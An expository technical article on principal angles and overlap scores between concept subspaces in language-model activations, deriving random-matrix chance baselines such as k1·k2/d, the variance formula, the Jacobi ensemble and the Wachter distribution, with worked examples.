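# Chance-level principal angles between random subspaces in high-dimensional activation space

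## Subspaces, principal angles and overlap scores

Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other, much as an ordinary angle describes how two lines cross. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks use them to compare concepts. For example, they estimate one subspace that carries information about refusal and another that carries information about flattery, then measure how far the two overlap. Unrelated subspaces also overlap, usually a little and sometimes a great deal, so a measured overlap means little unless we know how much to expect by chance. Researchers can calculate much of this baseline exactly with random-matrix theory, the branch of probability that deals with large matrices of random numbers, but they have to estimate the rest from simulations and the data themselves.

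### Why a concept may need several directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. After any given layer, the model's internal state at one token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries. Each vector is a point in a 4,096-dimensional real vector space, called the activation space. The dimension of this space, written d, is the ambient dimension.

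The simplest way to represent a concept is as a single direction in this space, where moving along the direction means more or less of the concept. Some concepts need more dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, arrange the seven days of the week in calendar order around a circle, which requires a plane. A line can't preserve this arrangement because it has two ends, while Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. Under the paper's definition, a feature is genuinely multi-dimensional only if no rotation and shift can split it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

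Researchers disagree about what lies between the days on the circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that the circle consists of seven separate states, because steering the model around it at an early layer changes the model's behaviour in steps. Even if the states are separate, they still lie in a plane.

Emotions also take up more than one direction. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) computed one vector for each of 27 emotions and looked for two properties that psychologists use to describe feelings: valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (calm or activated). One direction captured valence well. No single component had a correlation above 0.54 with arousal, but a combination of several reached 0.87. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) did something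 similar with 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The leading direction held 26% of the variance among the emotion vectors and tracked valence. The next held 15% and tracked arousal. A plane through those two directions leaves out about 59% of the variance, and researchers partly decide for themselves how many directions to keep.

### Getting a subspace out of data

A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a set of vectors, and its rank is the number of independent directions it contains. One way to get these vectors is to average activations. Gupta and colleagues put each weekday into 20 sentence templates and averaged the activations for each day, which gave seven class means. After the overall mean is subtracted, the seven points span at most six dimensions, and most of the weekday structure lies in two of them.

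Another way to get a subspace is to train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts a label from the activation vector. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct answer to a question and another to predict the model's answer. Each probe has one weight vector per answer option, and those vectors span its subspace.

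Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most, is another way to find a subspace for a concept. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) paired prompts that elicit a behaviour with prompts that suppress it, subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, and kept the top two components of the differences. They first removed the directions most tied to the model's final decision. Researchers often combine these methods. For example, *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026), a study of image networks, applies principal component analysis to class means. Different methods may return different subspaces for the same concept.

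### Principal angles

Two subspaces, A of rank k1 and B of rank k2, with k1 the smaller, have k1 principal angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in A and a unit vector in B. Each later angle is again the smallest available, but the vector from A must be perpendicular to those already used from A, and likewise for B. The resulting angles lie between 0° and 90°, in increasing order. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives this stepwise definition and credits it to Björck and Golub (1973).

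In practice nobody needs to run the search. Choose an orthonormal basis for each subspace, meaning vectors of length one that are all perpendicular to each other. Write the basis of A as the columns of a matrix U, with d rows and k1 columns, and the basis of B as the columns of V. The matrix UᵀV then has only k1 rows and k2 columns, and its entries are the dot products between the two sets of basis vectors. A singular value decomposition factors this matrix into a rotation, a set of non-negative stretching factors (the singular values) and another rotation. The singular values are the cosines of the principal angles:

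cos θᵢ = σᵢ(UᵀV), for i = 1, …, k1.

*Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) explains why the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. Any unit vector in A has the form Ua, where a is a unit vector of k1 coefficients, and any unit vector in B likewise has the form Vb. Their dot product is aᵀ(UᵀV)b. Its maximum is the largest singular value of UᵀV, which is therefore the cosine of the smallest angle. Maximising again over unit vectors orthogonal to those already chosen in each subspace gives the next singular value, and so on.

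Probe weights and class means are rarely orthonormal, and unless a researcher orthonormalizes them first, the singular values of UᵀV are not the cosines of the principal angles. The choice of orthonormal basis does not matter, because changing the basis of A only multiplies UᵀV by an orthogonal matrix, which leaves the singular values unchanged. Aubrun (2021) notes in *Principal Angles Between Random Subspaces and Polynomials in Two Free Projections* that the angles are unique, although the vectors that attain them may not be.

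Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2025), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, trace these quantities to Jordan's work in geometry (1875) and Hotelling's in statistics (1936). Hotelling asked how strongly some combination of one group of variables can correlate with some combination of another. If the variables have mean zero, the correlation between two of them is the cosine of the angle between their vectors of observations. Each group of variables spans a subspace, and the "canonical correlations" of statistics are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The ambient dimension in the statistical literature is the number of observations, whereas in activation space it is the width of the network.

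### Overlap scores

A list of angles is unwieldy, so most studies reduce it to one number. The usual route goes through projectors. The projector onto A is the d-by-d matrix P = UUᵀ, which sends any vector to its shadow in A, and the projector onto B is Q = VVᵀ. The total overlap of the two subspaces is

trace(PQ) = ‖UᵀV‖² = cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ₁,

where ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV. Papers use the projector form and the UᵀV form interchangeably, and *Flag Varieties* (2026) points out that they agree. The squared cosines are also eigenvalues of PQ, a fact that matters for the random-matrix results. Total overlap runs from 0 to k1. Dividing it by k1 gives the normalised overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and is simply the mean squared cosine.

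*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) shows that, for subspaces A and B of equal rank, the normalised overlap is the average share of squared length that the basis vectors of B lose when the part of each that lies in A is removed. The overlap does not measure how much of the concept's meaning is lost with it.

A score of 1 means that the larger subspace contains the smaller. Sharma and colleagues describe it as meaning the subspaces are identical, but that holds only when their ranks are equal. For example, a single direction inside a rank-1,000 subspace scores 1 against that subspace.

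### A worked example

Four dimensions are enough to see all of this by hand. Let plane A have the basis (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Let plane B have the basis

v₁ = (0.4, 0.4, 0.8, −0.2) and v₂ = (0.4, 0.4, −0.2, 0.8).

Each vector has squared length 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.04 = 1, and their dot product is 0.16 + 0.16 − 0.16 − 0.16 = 0, so the basis is orthonormal. All four entries of UᵀV equal 0.4, so each basis vector of one plane is about 66° from each basis vector of the other, but 66° is not a principal angle between the planes.

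The two-by-two matrix filled with 0.4 has singular values 0.8 and 0, so the principal angles are 36.9° and 90°. The closest directions are (1, 1, 0, 0) in A and v₁ + v₂ = (0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6) in B. The remaining pair, (1, −1, 0, 0) in A and v₁ − v₂ = (0, 0, 1, −1) in B, is perpendicular. The total overlap is 0.8² + 0² = 0.64, and the normalised overlap is 0.32. This equals the fraction of squared length that v₁ and v₂ each lose when their first two coordinates are deleted, 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.

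Now compare A with another plane, C, that makes two equal angles of 55.6° with it. The squared cosines are 0.32 and 0.32, so the normalised overlap is the same as before. The other summaries in use are not the same:

| Summary | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared cosine (normalised overlap) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Mean cosine | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Mean angle | 63.4° | 55.6° |
| Smallest angle | 36.9° | 55.6° |
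| Largest angle | 90° | 55.6° |

Plane B is closer to A than plane C is by the smallest angle, but C is closer by the mean cosine, the mean angle or the largest angle. The two tie by the mean squared cosine. These five summaries measure different things, so readers can compare scores from different studies only if they know which summary each study used.

Published studies summarize principal angles differently. Sharma and colleagues use the mean squared cosine, Feucht and colleagues the mean cosine, and Park and colleagues the mean angle. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* uses the smallest angle. For AlexNet, this loses no information, because the study compares a line with a plane, which have only one principal angle. For its other networks, the study compares two planes, which have two principal angles, so reporting only the smallest omits the other. The largest angle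 has the opposite bias, because one perpendicular pair of principal vectors makes it 90°, however close the other pairs are.

### Why a score needs a null distribution

Two random subspaces of equal rank k in a d-dimensional space have an average normalised overlap of k/d, as *Keep It CALM* (2026) records beside its definition of the score. Suppose a study reports an overlap of 0.1 in an activation space of 4,096 dimensions. If both subspaces have rank 4, the chance average is about 0.001, and the measured value is about a hundred times larger. If both have rank 1,000, the chance average is about 0.24, more than twice the measured value. The two subspaces are then closer to perpendicular than random ones would be, so it would be a mistake to read 0.1 as a sign of shared structure.

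Angles near 90° are easily mistaken for evidence of learned separation. Gupta and colleagues report that in Llama-3.1-8B the main direction for clock time makes an angle of 88° with the weekday plane. A random line in 4,096 dimensions would typically make an angle of nearly 89° with any given plane, so the 88° alone is no evidence that training separated the two. Their causal evidence is stronger. Steering halfway towards the next day along the weekday circle moved the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the plane moved it by one to two hours.

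Both cases lack a null distribution, which describes the values a score would take, and how often, if a stated assumption of "no relationship" were true. A researcher can simulate one by generating many pairs of subspaces that satisfy the assumption, computing the same score for each pair, and checking how often these scores match or exceed the measured value. The chance average is not enough, because a score twice that average may be routine if the null distribution is wide and close to impossible if it is narrow.

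Park and colleagues show how even a simple baseline helps interpret the angles between subspaces. The mean angle between their two probe subspaces is 60° to 80° in the middle layers and approaches 90° in later layers. Matched random subspaces average about 88.7°, so even 80°, which is nearly perpendicular, is a clear sign of overlap, and only the later layers come near chance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a much larger gap. The overlap expected by chance between rank-4 subspaces in 5,120 dimensions is 0.00078, and persona subspaces from different domains overlap about 657 times as much. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, so the paper bases its main claim on a different measurement.

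The chance level of overlap depends on what "no relationship" means. Uniformly random subspaces are the easiest to analyse, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and two unrelated concepts may both use the same few high-variance directions.

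## The expected overlap of two random subspaces

In the simplest model of unrelated subspaces, their orientations are independent and uniformly random. Subspaces of rank k1 and k2 in a d-dimensional space then have an average total overlap of exactly k1·k2/d. The proof is short, and a longer calculation gives the spread around this average.

### Drawing a subspace at random

A uniform random subspace of a given rank is drawn from the only distribution over subspaces of that rank that is unchanged by rotations and reflections of the space. Aubrun calls this distribution the Haar measure. The isotropic null is the distribution of an overlap score between two independent uniform random subspaces.

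One way to draw such a subspace on a computer is to fill a d × k matrix with independent standard normal numbers and take the span of its columns. The probability density of a column depends only on its length, so every rotated copy of it is equally likely. *Random fusion frames are nearly equiangular and tight* (2013) starts from random unit vectors instead, which gives the same distribution of subspaces because rescaling a vector does not change its span. Either way, the columns still need orthonormalizing.

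Drawing the entries from other distributions can make the baseline far too high. Numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, for example, are all positive, so every column leans towards (1, 1, …, 1), and any two columns have a cosine of about 0.75 in high dimensions. Subspaces spanned by such columns therefore nearly share a direction.

### Deriving the average

Let A be a fixed subspace with projector P, and let B be a uniform random subspace of rank k2 with projector Q. E[ ] denotes the average over draws of B. The main step is to find the average projector, E[Q]. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) does this using symmetry alone.

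If a rotation R moves B, the projector changes from Q to RQRᵀ. But rotations do not change the distribution of B, so they cannot change the average either:

E[Q] = R·E[Q]·Rᵀ, for every rotation R.

Very few matrices have this property. Let R flip the sign of coordinate i. Every entry of E[Q] that links i to another coordinate then changes sign, yet it has to stay the same, so it must be zero. Next let R swap two coordinates. This swaps two diagonal entries, so all the diagonal entries must be equal. The average projector is therefore c·I, a multiple of the identity matrix. A projector of rank k2 has trace k2 and the identity has trace d, so c = k2/d and

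E[Q] = (k2/d)·I.

The average total overlap follows, because P is fixed and the trace is linear:

E[trace(PQ)] = trace(P·E[Q]) = (k2/d)·trace(P) = k1·k2/d.

On average, any fixed vector has a fraction k2/d of its squared length inside B, a result that *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory* (2026) also uses. A is spanned by k1 perpendicular unit vectors, so their average squared lengths inside B add up to k1·k2/d.

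*Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) gets the same answer with a calculation it credits to the mathematician Joel Tropp. Each basis vector q of B is, on its own, a uniformly random unit vector, so E[qqᵀ] = I/d. Summing over the k2 basis vectors gives E[Q] = (k2/d)I. The basis vectors depend on each other because they must be perpendicular, but the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even for dependent variables.

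The result is exact in every dimension. Two random planes in four dimensions have an average total overlap of 2·2/4 = 1, or a normalised overlap of 0.5. Planes A and B in the worked example have a normalised overlap of 0.32, so they overlap less than an average random pair, even though their smallest angle is only 36.9°.

Only B has to be random, so A can be a subspace measured in a real network, with any amount of structure. The whole distribution of the overlap is the same for every fixed A of a given rank, because rotating both subspaces together leaves the angles between them unchanged. Absil, Edelman and Koev use this in *On the largest principal angle between random subspaces* to place one subspace along the first few coordinate axes and randomise only the other.

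The same average holds when directions are weighted. Wang and colleagues replace P with a matrix that measures how sensitive a language model's training loss is to each direction in its activation space. Their probe for 16 parts of speech in Pythia-410M, a small open model with d = 1,024, has rank 15. A random 15-dimensional subspace would capture 15/1,024 of the total sensitivity on average, or about 1.5%.

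### Scores with different chance levels

Dividing the total overlap by the smaller rank, k1, gives an expected normalised overlap of k2/d. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) writes this as max(k1, k2)/d, which for equal ranks is the k/d mentioned earlier. The smaller rank does not affect this value. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rank-1,000 subspace has an expected normalised overlap of about 0.24 with either a single line or another rank-1,000 subspace.

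*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) uses the equal-rank form to compare the top 16 directions of weight changes from separate training runs. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, these directions overlapped by 0.32 between two supervised fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, compared with 0.04 for random subspaces.

Papers do not all divide by the same quantity, and some take a square root. Here is the same chance overlap in four versions, for ranks 10 and 100 in 4,096 dimensions:

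| Score | Chance level | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total overlap | k1·k2/d | 0.244 |
| Total overlap ÷ smaller rank | k2/d | 0.0244 |
| Total overlap ÷ larger rank | k1/d | 0.0024 |
| Square root of (total overlap ÷ smaller rank) | about √(k2/d) | 0.156 |

The last entry is approximate because the average of a square root is slightly below the square root of the average. A reader who mistook the square-root version for the normalised overlap would compare 0.156 with a chance level of 0.0244 and wrongly conclude that the overlap was about six times what chance predicts.

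Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, use this square-root score to compare a model's activations on correct and incorrect answers. They split the coordinates of the activation vector into a small group with unusually large average activations, about 5% of the total, and the remaining 95%. The subspaces for correct and incorrect answers overlap almost completely within the small group and less within the large one. However, the ambient dimension of each comparison is the number of coordinates in the group. At equal ranks, the chance score is therefore about √(95/5) ≈ 4.4 times as high in the small group, so unrelated subspaces would also overlap more there.

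The k/d rule applies only to the mean squared cosine. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* tests several scores on 50 pairs of random subspaces in 2,048 dimensions. With ranks at 5% of the dimension, the normalised overlap averaged 0.0496, close to the expected 0.05. A score based on the angles themselves, also scaled to equal 1 for identical subspaces, averaged 0.119.

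### Two random lines

When both ranks are 1 there is a single angle, and its whole distribution has a simple formula. Put the fixed line along the first coordinate axis and let the random line follow a vector g of independent standard normal numbers. Then

cos²θ = g₁² / (g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²).

The d fractions of this kind, one for each coordinate, add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each has mean 1/d. To get the full distribution, we can use a standard fact about normal variables. If we divide the sum of m of their squares by the sum of m + n of them, including those m, the ratio follows a Beta(m/2, n/2) distribution. Here m = 1 and n = d − 1, so the squared cosine follows Beta(1/2, (d−1)/2). Its density, which Absil and colleagues give, is

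f(x) = Γ(d/2) / [Γ(1/2)·Γ((d−1)/2)] · x^(−1/2) · (1−x)^((d−3)/2), for x between 0 and 1,

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For a line and a rank-k2 subspace, the same argument with m = k2 gives Beta(k2/2, (d−k2)/2).

The density of the angle θ is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). In two dimensions, all angles between 0° and 90° are equally likely. In three, the density is proportional to sin θ, so wider angles are more likely. In 4,096 dimensions, the exponent is 4,094, and almost all of the probability lies within a couple of degrees of 90°.

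Since the squared cosine averages 1/d, a typical cosine is about 1/√d. For d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, an angle of 89.1°. About 95% of random pairs have a cosine below 0.031. Fewer than one in a billion reaches 0.1, although a correlation of that size would count as negligible in most fields.

The distribution is also skewed. In high dimensions, about 68% of random pairs have a squared cosine below the average of 1/d, and the median is about 0.45/d. This affects studies that report the logarithm of the ratio between a measured value and chance, as Wang and colleagues do in base 2. They point out that the average score for random subspaces is below zero. For two random lines in high dimensions, the average is about −1.8, so a moderately negative score is not evidence that a network has kept two directions apart.

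Bykhovskaya and Gorin give the same Beta distribution for the squared sample correlation between two independent, mean-zero normal variables, with d as the number of observations.

### How far the overlap strays from its average

For higher ranks, we can compute the variance from the entries of a random matrix. We choose coordinates so that A lies along the first k1 axes, and extend the random basis of B to a full d-by-d random orthogonal matrix. UᵀV is then the top-left k1-by-k2 block of that matrix, and the total overlap is the sum of its k1·k2 squared entries. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* does this calculation for equal ranks, and unequal ranks are hardly more difficult.

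The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of terms, including each term with itself. So we need the average product of two squared entries, r²s², in each possible arrangement:

- If r and s are the same entry, the average is 3/[d(d+2)]. The 3 is the average fourth power of a standard normal number, and d(d+2) is the average fourth power of the length of a normal vector.
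- If they share a row or a column, the average is 1/[d(d+2)], because the squares of two independent standard normal numbers have an average product of 1.
- If they share neither, the average is (d+1)/[(d−1)d(d+2)]. This follows from the other averages, because the squared entries in each row add up to 1. Multiplying r² by the sum of the squares in another row must give r² back, whose average is 1/d. One term in that sum shares r's column, and the other d − 1 terms split the remainder equally.

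Subtracting 1/d², the product of the two means, turns these averages into covariances:

| Two entries | Covariance of their squares | Number of ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The same entry | 2(d−1) / [d²(d+2)] | k1·k2 |
| Same row, different columns | −2 / [d²(d+2)] | k1·k2·(k2−1) |
| Same column, different rows | −2 / [d²(d+2)] | k1·k2·(k1−1) |
| Different rows and columns | 2 / [d²(d−1)(d+2)] | k1·k2·(k1−1)(k2−1) |

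The negative signs make sense: a large entry leaves less squared length for the rest of its row and column. Now multiply each covariance by its number of pairs and add. Every term contains the factor 2·k1·k2 / [d²(d−1)(d+2)], and what remains is

(d−1)² − (d−1)(k2−1) − (d−1)(k1−1) + (k1−1)(k2−1) = (d−k1)(d−k2).

The variance of the total overlap is therefore

Var = 2·k1·k2·(d−k1)(d−k2) / [d²(d−1)(d+2)].

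With k1 = k2 = 1, this becomes 2(d−1)/[d²(d+2)], the variance of the Beta(1/2, (d−1)/2) distribution. With k1 = 1 and any k2, it agrees with a formula Wang and colleagues derive separately for one random direction and an arbitrary fixed matrix. If either subspace fills the whole space, the variance is zero because the overlap always equals the dimension of the other subspace.

When both ranks are small compared with d, the standard deviation is about √(2·k1·k2)/d. Dividing by the mean gives a relative spread of about √(2/(k1·k2)), which is 141% for two lines, 35% for two rank-4 subspaces and 14% for two rank-10 subspaces. An overlap of twice the chance average is therefore unremarkable for two lines but very unusual for two rank-10 subspaces.

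Two random rank-10 subspaces in 4,096 dimensions have a mean total overlap of 100/4,096 = 0.0244, with a standard deviation of about 0.0034. Dividing both by 10 gives a mean normalised overlap of 0.0024 and a standard deviation of 0.00034. A measured normalised overlap of 0.005, although small, is more than seven standard deviations above the mean, and random pairs reach it less than once in a million draws.

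Using a normal curve to convert standard deviations into probabilities is inaccurate at small ranks, because the distribution has a longer tail on the high side. It would make the 0.005 in this example look even rarer than it is. At higher ranks the normal curve works well. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* tests it on 100,000 random pairs with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, where each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) reads and writes through rank-64 subspaces of a 768-dimensional space. The formulas give a mean total overlap of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 0.11, and a normal curve with those values fits the simulated distribution closely.

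### What the formulas assume

Both formulas require the two subspaces to be independent, as well as uniform random individually. If B is always a copy of A, both can be uniform random, but their normalised overlap is always 1. Real studies can violate independence less obviously, for example by estimating two concept subspaces from the same prompts. The same sampling noise then enters both estimates and can make them overlap.

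The formulas also assume rotational symmetry, though the mean needs much less of it than the variance. The proof of the mean used only sign flips and swaps of coordinates, so it also covers subspaces that lie along randomly chosen coordinate axes. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* explains this case with coloured balls. Suppose red balls are placed in k1 of d boxes at random and, independently, blue balls are placed in k2 of them. The total overlap is the number of boxes that contain both colours, which is k1·k2/d on average.

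However, the variance is (d+2)/2 times as large as for uniform random subspaces. With ten axes each in 4,096 dimensions, about 98% of pairs share no axis and have zero overlap, while nearly all the rest share one and have a total overlap of 1. The standard deviation is 0.16, compared with 0.0034 for uniform random subspaces. A simulation with the correct average can therefore still produce a badly wrong null distribution.

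Neither formula assumes that a network's activations follow a normal distribution. Normally distributed numbers are only a convenient way to draw random directions. The formulas also don't require d to be large, although approximations such as the relative spread of √(2/(k1·k2)) do.

Rotational symmetry is the hardest of these assumptions to defend for real networks. *Keep It CALM* compares subspaces for unrelated, harmless categories of words in a text encoder with d = 768. Their normalised overlap averages 0.021 over ranks k from 4 to 12, while k/d runs from 0.005 to 0.016. These subspaces overlap more than uniform random ones would, probably because they share some high-variance directions.

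## The distribution of the individual angles

The average total overlap does not determine the size of any one angle. In the worked example, two pairs of planes had the same overlap but very different smallest angles, so a study that reports the smallest angle needs the chance distribution of that angle. Statisticians have known the joint distribution of all the angles since 1939. It is exact in every dimension, and it becomes much simpler when both ranks are either small compared with d or a sizeable fraction of d.

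### The Jacobi ensemble

Write x₁, …, xₖ₁ for the squared cosines of the principal angles between two independent uniform random subspaces, with k1 ≤ k2 and k1 + k2 ≤ d. Their joint density is proportional to

∏ᵢ xᵢ^((k2−k1−1)/2) · (1−xᵢ)^((d−k1−k2−1)/2) × ∏ᵢ<ⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where ∏ denotes a product, first over all the angles and then over all pairs of angles. Mathematicians call this distribution the Jacobi ensemble. When k1 = 1 there are no pairs, and the formula reduces to the Beta(k2/2, (d−k2)/2) distribution for a line and a subspace.

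The factor in 1 − xᵢ keeps the angles large. For two rank-10 subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, its exponent is 2,037.5, so the density drops sharply as a squared cosine rises above zero. The exponent of the factor in xᵢ depends on the difference between the ranks. Equal ranks give an exponent of −1/2, which raises the density very close to 90°. If k2 exceeds k1 by two or more, the exponent is positive and the density falls to zero at exactly 90°, because that angle would require some direction in A to be perpendicular to all of the larger subspace.

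When k1 + k2 is greater than d, the two subspaces must intersect. Bykhovskaya and Gorin point out that k1 + k2 − d of the cosines equal 1 in every draw, and that another Jacobi ensemble describes the rest.

According to Johnstone's *Multivariate Analysis and Jacobi Ensembles* (2008), five statisticians (Fisher, Girshick, Hsu, Mood and Roy) derived the density at about the same time. T. W. Anderson's *Multiple discoveries* (2007) recounts the history. One of the density's main uses was the multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA), which tests whether several groups differ in their average values on several measurements. The test compares a matrix of between-group variation with a matrix of within-group variation, and if the groups do not differ, the resulting eigenvalues follow the density above. For this reason, many papers call it the MANOVA ensemble. *Random Hyperplanes, Generalized Singular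 Values & "What's My β?"* (Edelman and Wang, 2018) traces the name "Jacobi ensemble" to a 1964 physics paper on energy levels.

### Where the density comes from

Bykhovskaya and Gorin sketch the proof in two main steps. The first turns the geometry into a comparison of two random matrices, and the second finds the density of their ratio.

Only the relative position of the subspaces matters, so we can rotate the space until B lies along the first k2 coordinate axes. Let the columns of a d × k1 matrix G of independent standard normal numbers span A. Split G into its top k2 rows, G₁, and its bottom d − k2 rows, G₂. A vector in A has the form Ga, where a holds k1 coefficients. The part of it inside B is G₁a, and the part outside is G₂a. Now define

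W₁ = G₁ᵀG₁ and W₂ = G₂ᵀG₂.

The squared length of Ga inside B is aᵀW₁a, and its full squared length is aᵀ(W₁ + W₂)a. The squared cosine of the angle between Ga and B is therefore

aᵀW₁a / aᵀ(W₁ + W₂)a.

Finding the closest direction, then the next closest, and so on, is equivalent to finding the eigenvalues of (W₁ + W₂)⁻¹W₁, which are the squared cosines of the principal angles.

W₁ and W₂ are Wishart matrices. A Wishart matrix with n degrees of freedom is the matrix of dot products between the columns of a matrix with n rows of independent standard normal entries. W₁ has k2 degrees of freedom and W₂ has d − k2. They are independent because they share no entries of G. When k1 = 1, each is a single sum of squared normals, which gives the same ratio that produced the Beta distribution.

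For the second step, the density of a k1 × k1 Wishart matrix W with n degrees of freedom (n ≥ k1) is proportional to

det(W)^((n−k1−1)/2) · exp(−trace(W)/2).

Multiply the densities of W₁ and W₂. The exponential parts combine into a function of the sum C = W₁ + W₂ alone. After a change of variables to C and M = C^(−1/2) W₁ C^(−1/2), everything that involves C separates and integrates out. What remains is a density for M proportional to

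det(M)^((k2−k1−1)/2) · det(I − M)^((d−k1−k2−1)/2).

The eigenvalues of M are the squared cosines xᵢ, so det(M) is the product of the xᵢ and det(I − M) is the product of the 1 − xᵢ. This accounts for both exponents. The case k1 + k2 > d needs separate treatment because W₂ then has too few degrees of freedom to be invertible.

### Why equal angles are rare

The last factor, the product of the differences |xᵢ − xⱼ|, appears when we switch from the entries of M to its eigenvalues. It makes the density zero wherever two angles are equal, an effect that mathematicians call repulsion.

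A two-by-two symmetric random matrix shows why small gaps between eigenvalues are rare. If the diagonal entries are a and b and the off-diagonal entry is c, the gap is √((a−b)² + 4c²), which is zero only if a = b and c = 0. For the gap to be smaller than ε, the point (a−b, 2c) must lie inside a disc of radius ε. For small ε, the probability of this is proportional to the disc's area, and so to ε². The probability density of a small gap is therefore proportional to its size.

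In Edelman and Wang's geometric picture, projecting the unit ball of the random subspace onto the fixed one gives an ellipsoid whose semi-axis lengths are the cosines of the principal angles. If two cosines were equal, the cross-section containing the corresponding axes would be a circle, which almost never happens for a random subspace.

Planes in four dimensions make the effect concrete. With k1 = k2 = 2 and d = 4, both exponents are −1/2, and after converting from squared cosines to angles the density is proportional simply to |cos²θ₁ − cos²θ₂|. Integrating it gives the chance that the smallest angle is below t (in radians):

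P(θ₁ < t) = sin²t + (π/2 − t)·sin t·cos t.

About 80% of random pairs of planes have a smallest angle below t = 36.9°, the smallest angle between planes A and B. The median smallest angle is under 20°. Planes A and C have two equal angles of 55.6°, and the probability that a random pair has two equal angles is zero.

### Low ranks in a large space

Most concept subspaces have a handful of dimensions in a space of thousands, like the rank-16 subspaces that Feucht and colleagues compare in 4,096 dimensions. As d grows with the ranks fixed, the Jacobi ensemble has a simple limit in which the values d·cos²θᵢ are distributed like the eigenvalues of a k1 × k1 Wishart matrix with k2 degrees of freedom. Bykhovskaya and Gorin credit this result to Hsu (1941).

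This follows from the ratio (W₁ + W₂)⁻¹W₁. W₂ sums contributions from d − k2 rows, so for large d it is close to d times the identity matrix, while W₁ stays the same size. The ratio is then close to W₁/d. The cosines of the principal angles between two random subspaces are therefore distributed approximately like the singular values of a k1 × k2 matrix of independent standard normal numbers, divided by √d.

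For two random planes, the larger squared cosine averages (2 + π/2)/d ≈ 3.57/d and the smaller averages (2 − π/2)/d ≈ 0.43/d. These averages add up to 4/d, matching the formula for the total overlap, and the closest pair of directions accounts for 89% of that total. About 5% of random pairs of planes have a larger squared cosine above 8.6/d, which in 4,096 dimensions corresponds to a smallest angle below 87.4°.

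These numbers matter for *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, which reports the smallest angle. The study fixes the ranks of each network's subspaces throughout training, so the chance level is constant within a network but differs between networks. A line and a plane, as in AlexNet, have an average squared cosine of 2/d, whereas the closest directions of two planes, as in the other networks, average 3.57/d. Even with the same d, the two-plane networks would show smaller angles because of rank alone.

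The Wishart limit also gives chance levels for scores that the k/d rule does not cover, such as the mean cosine that Feucht and colleagues use. For two random rank-16 subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, the average cosine is about 0.053. The square root of k/d is 0.0625, which is too high because it estimates the root mean square of the cosines, and the root mean square of unequal numbers is always above their mean. The largest of the 16 cosines is typically about 0.115, more than twice the average.

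### Ranks that are a fraction of the dimension

When both ranks grow in proportion to d, the individual angles lose most of their randomness as a group. A histogram of the squared cosines from a single pair of subspaces settles onto a fixed curve, which Wachter (1980), in *The Limiting Empirical Measure of Multiple Discriminant Ratios*, derived along with tables for checking data against it. With c1 = k1/d, c2 = k2/d, c1 ≤ c2 and c1 + c2 < 1, the density of the Wachter distribution is

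w(x) = √((x − λ₋)(λ₊ − x)) / (2π·c1·x·(1 − x)), for x between λ₋ and λ₊,

and its edges are

λ± = (√(c2(1 − c1)) ± √(c1(1 − c2)))².

Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, notes that the distribution of squared cosines has mean c2, which is the expected normalised overlap, k2/d. The squared cosines can spread widely around that mean. For two rank-1,000 subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, the mean is 0.24 and the edges of the distribution are 0 and 0.74.

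The edges have a neater form as angles. Let α = arcsin√c1 and β = arcsin√c2. Then √c1 = sin α and √(1 − c1) = cos α, and likewise for β, so

√λ₊ = sin β·cos α + cos β·sin α = sin(α + β).

The largest cosine is therefore close to sin(α + β), and the sine of an angle is the cosine of 90° minus that angle. Hence

smallest angle ≈ 90° − arcsin√(k1/d) − arcsin√(k2/d).

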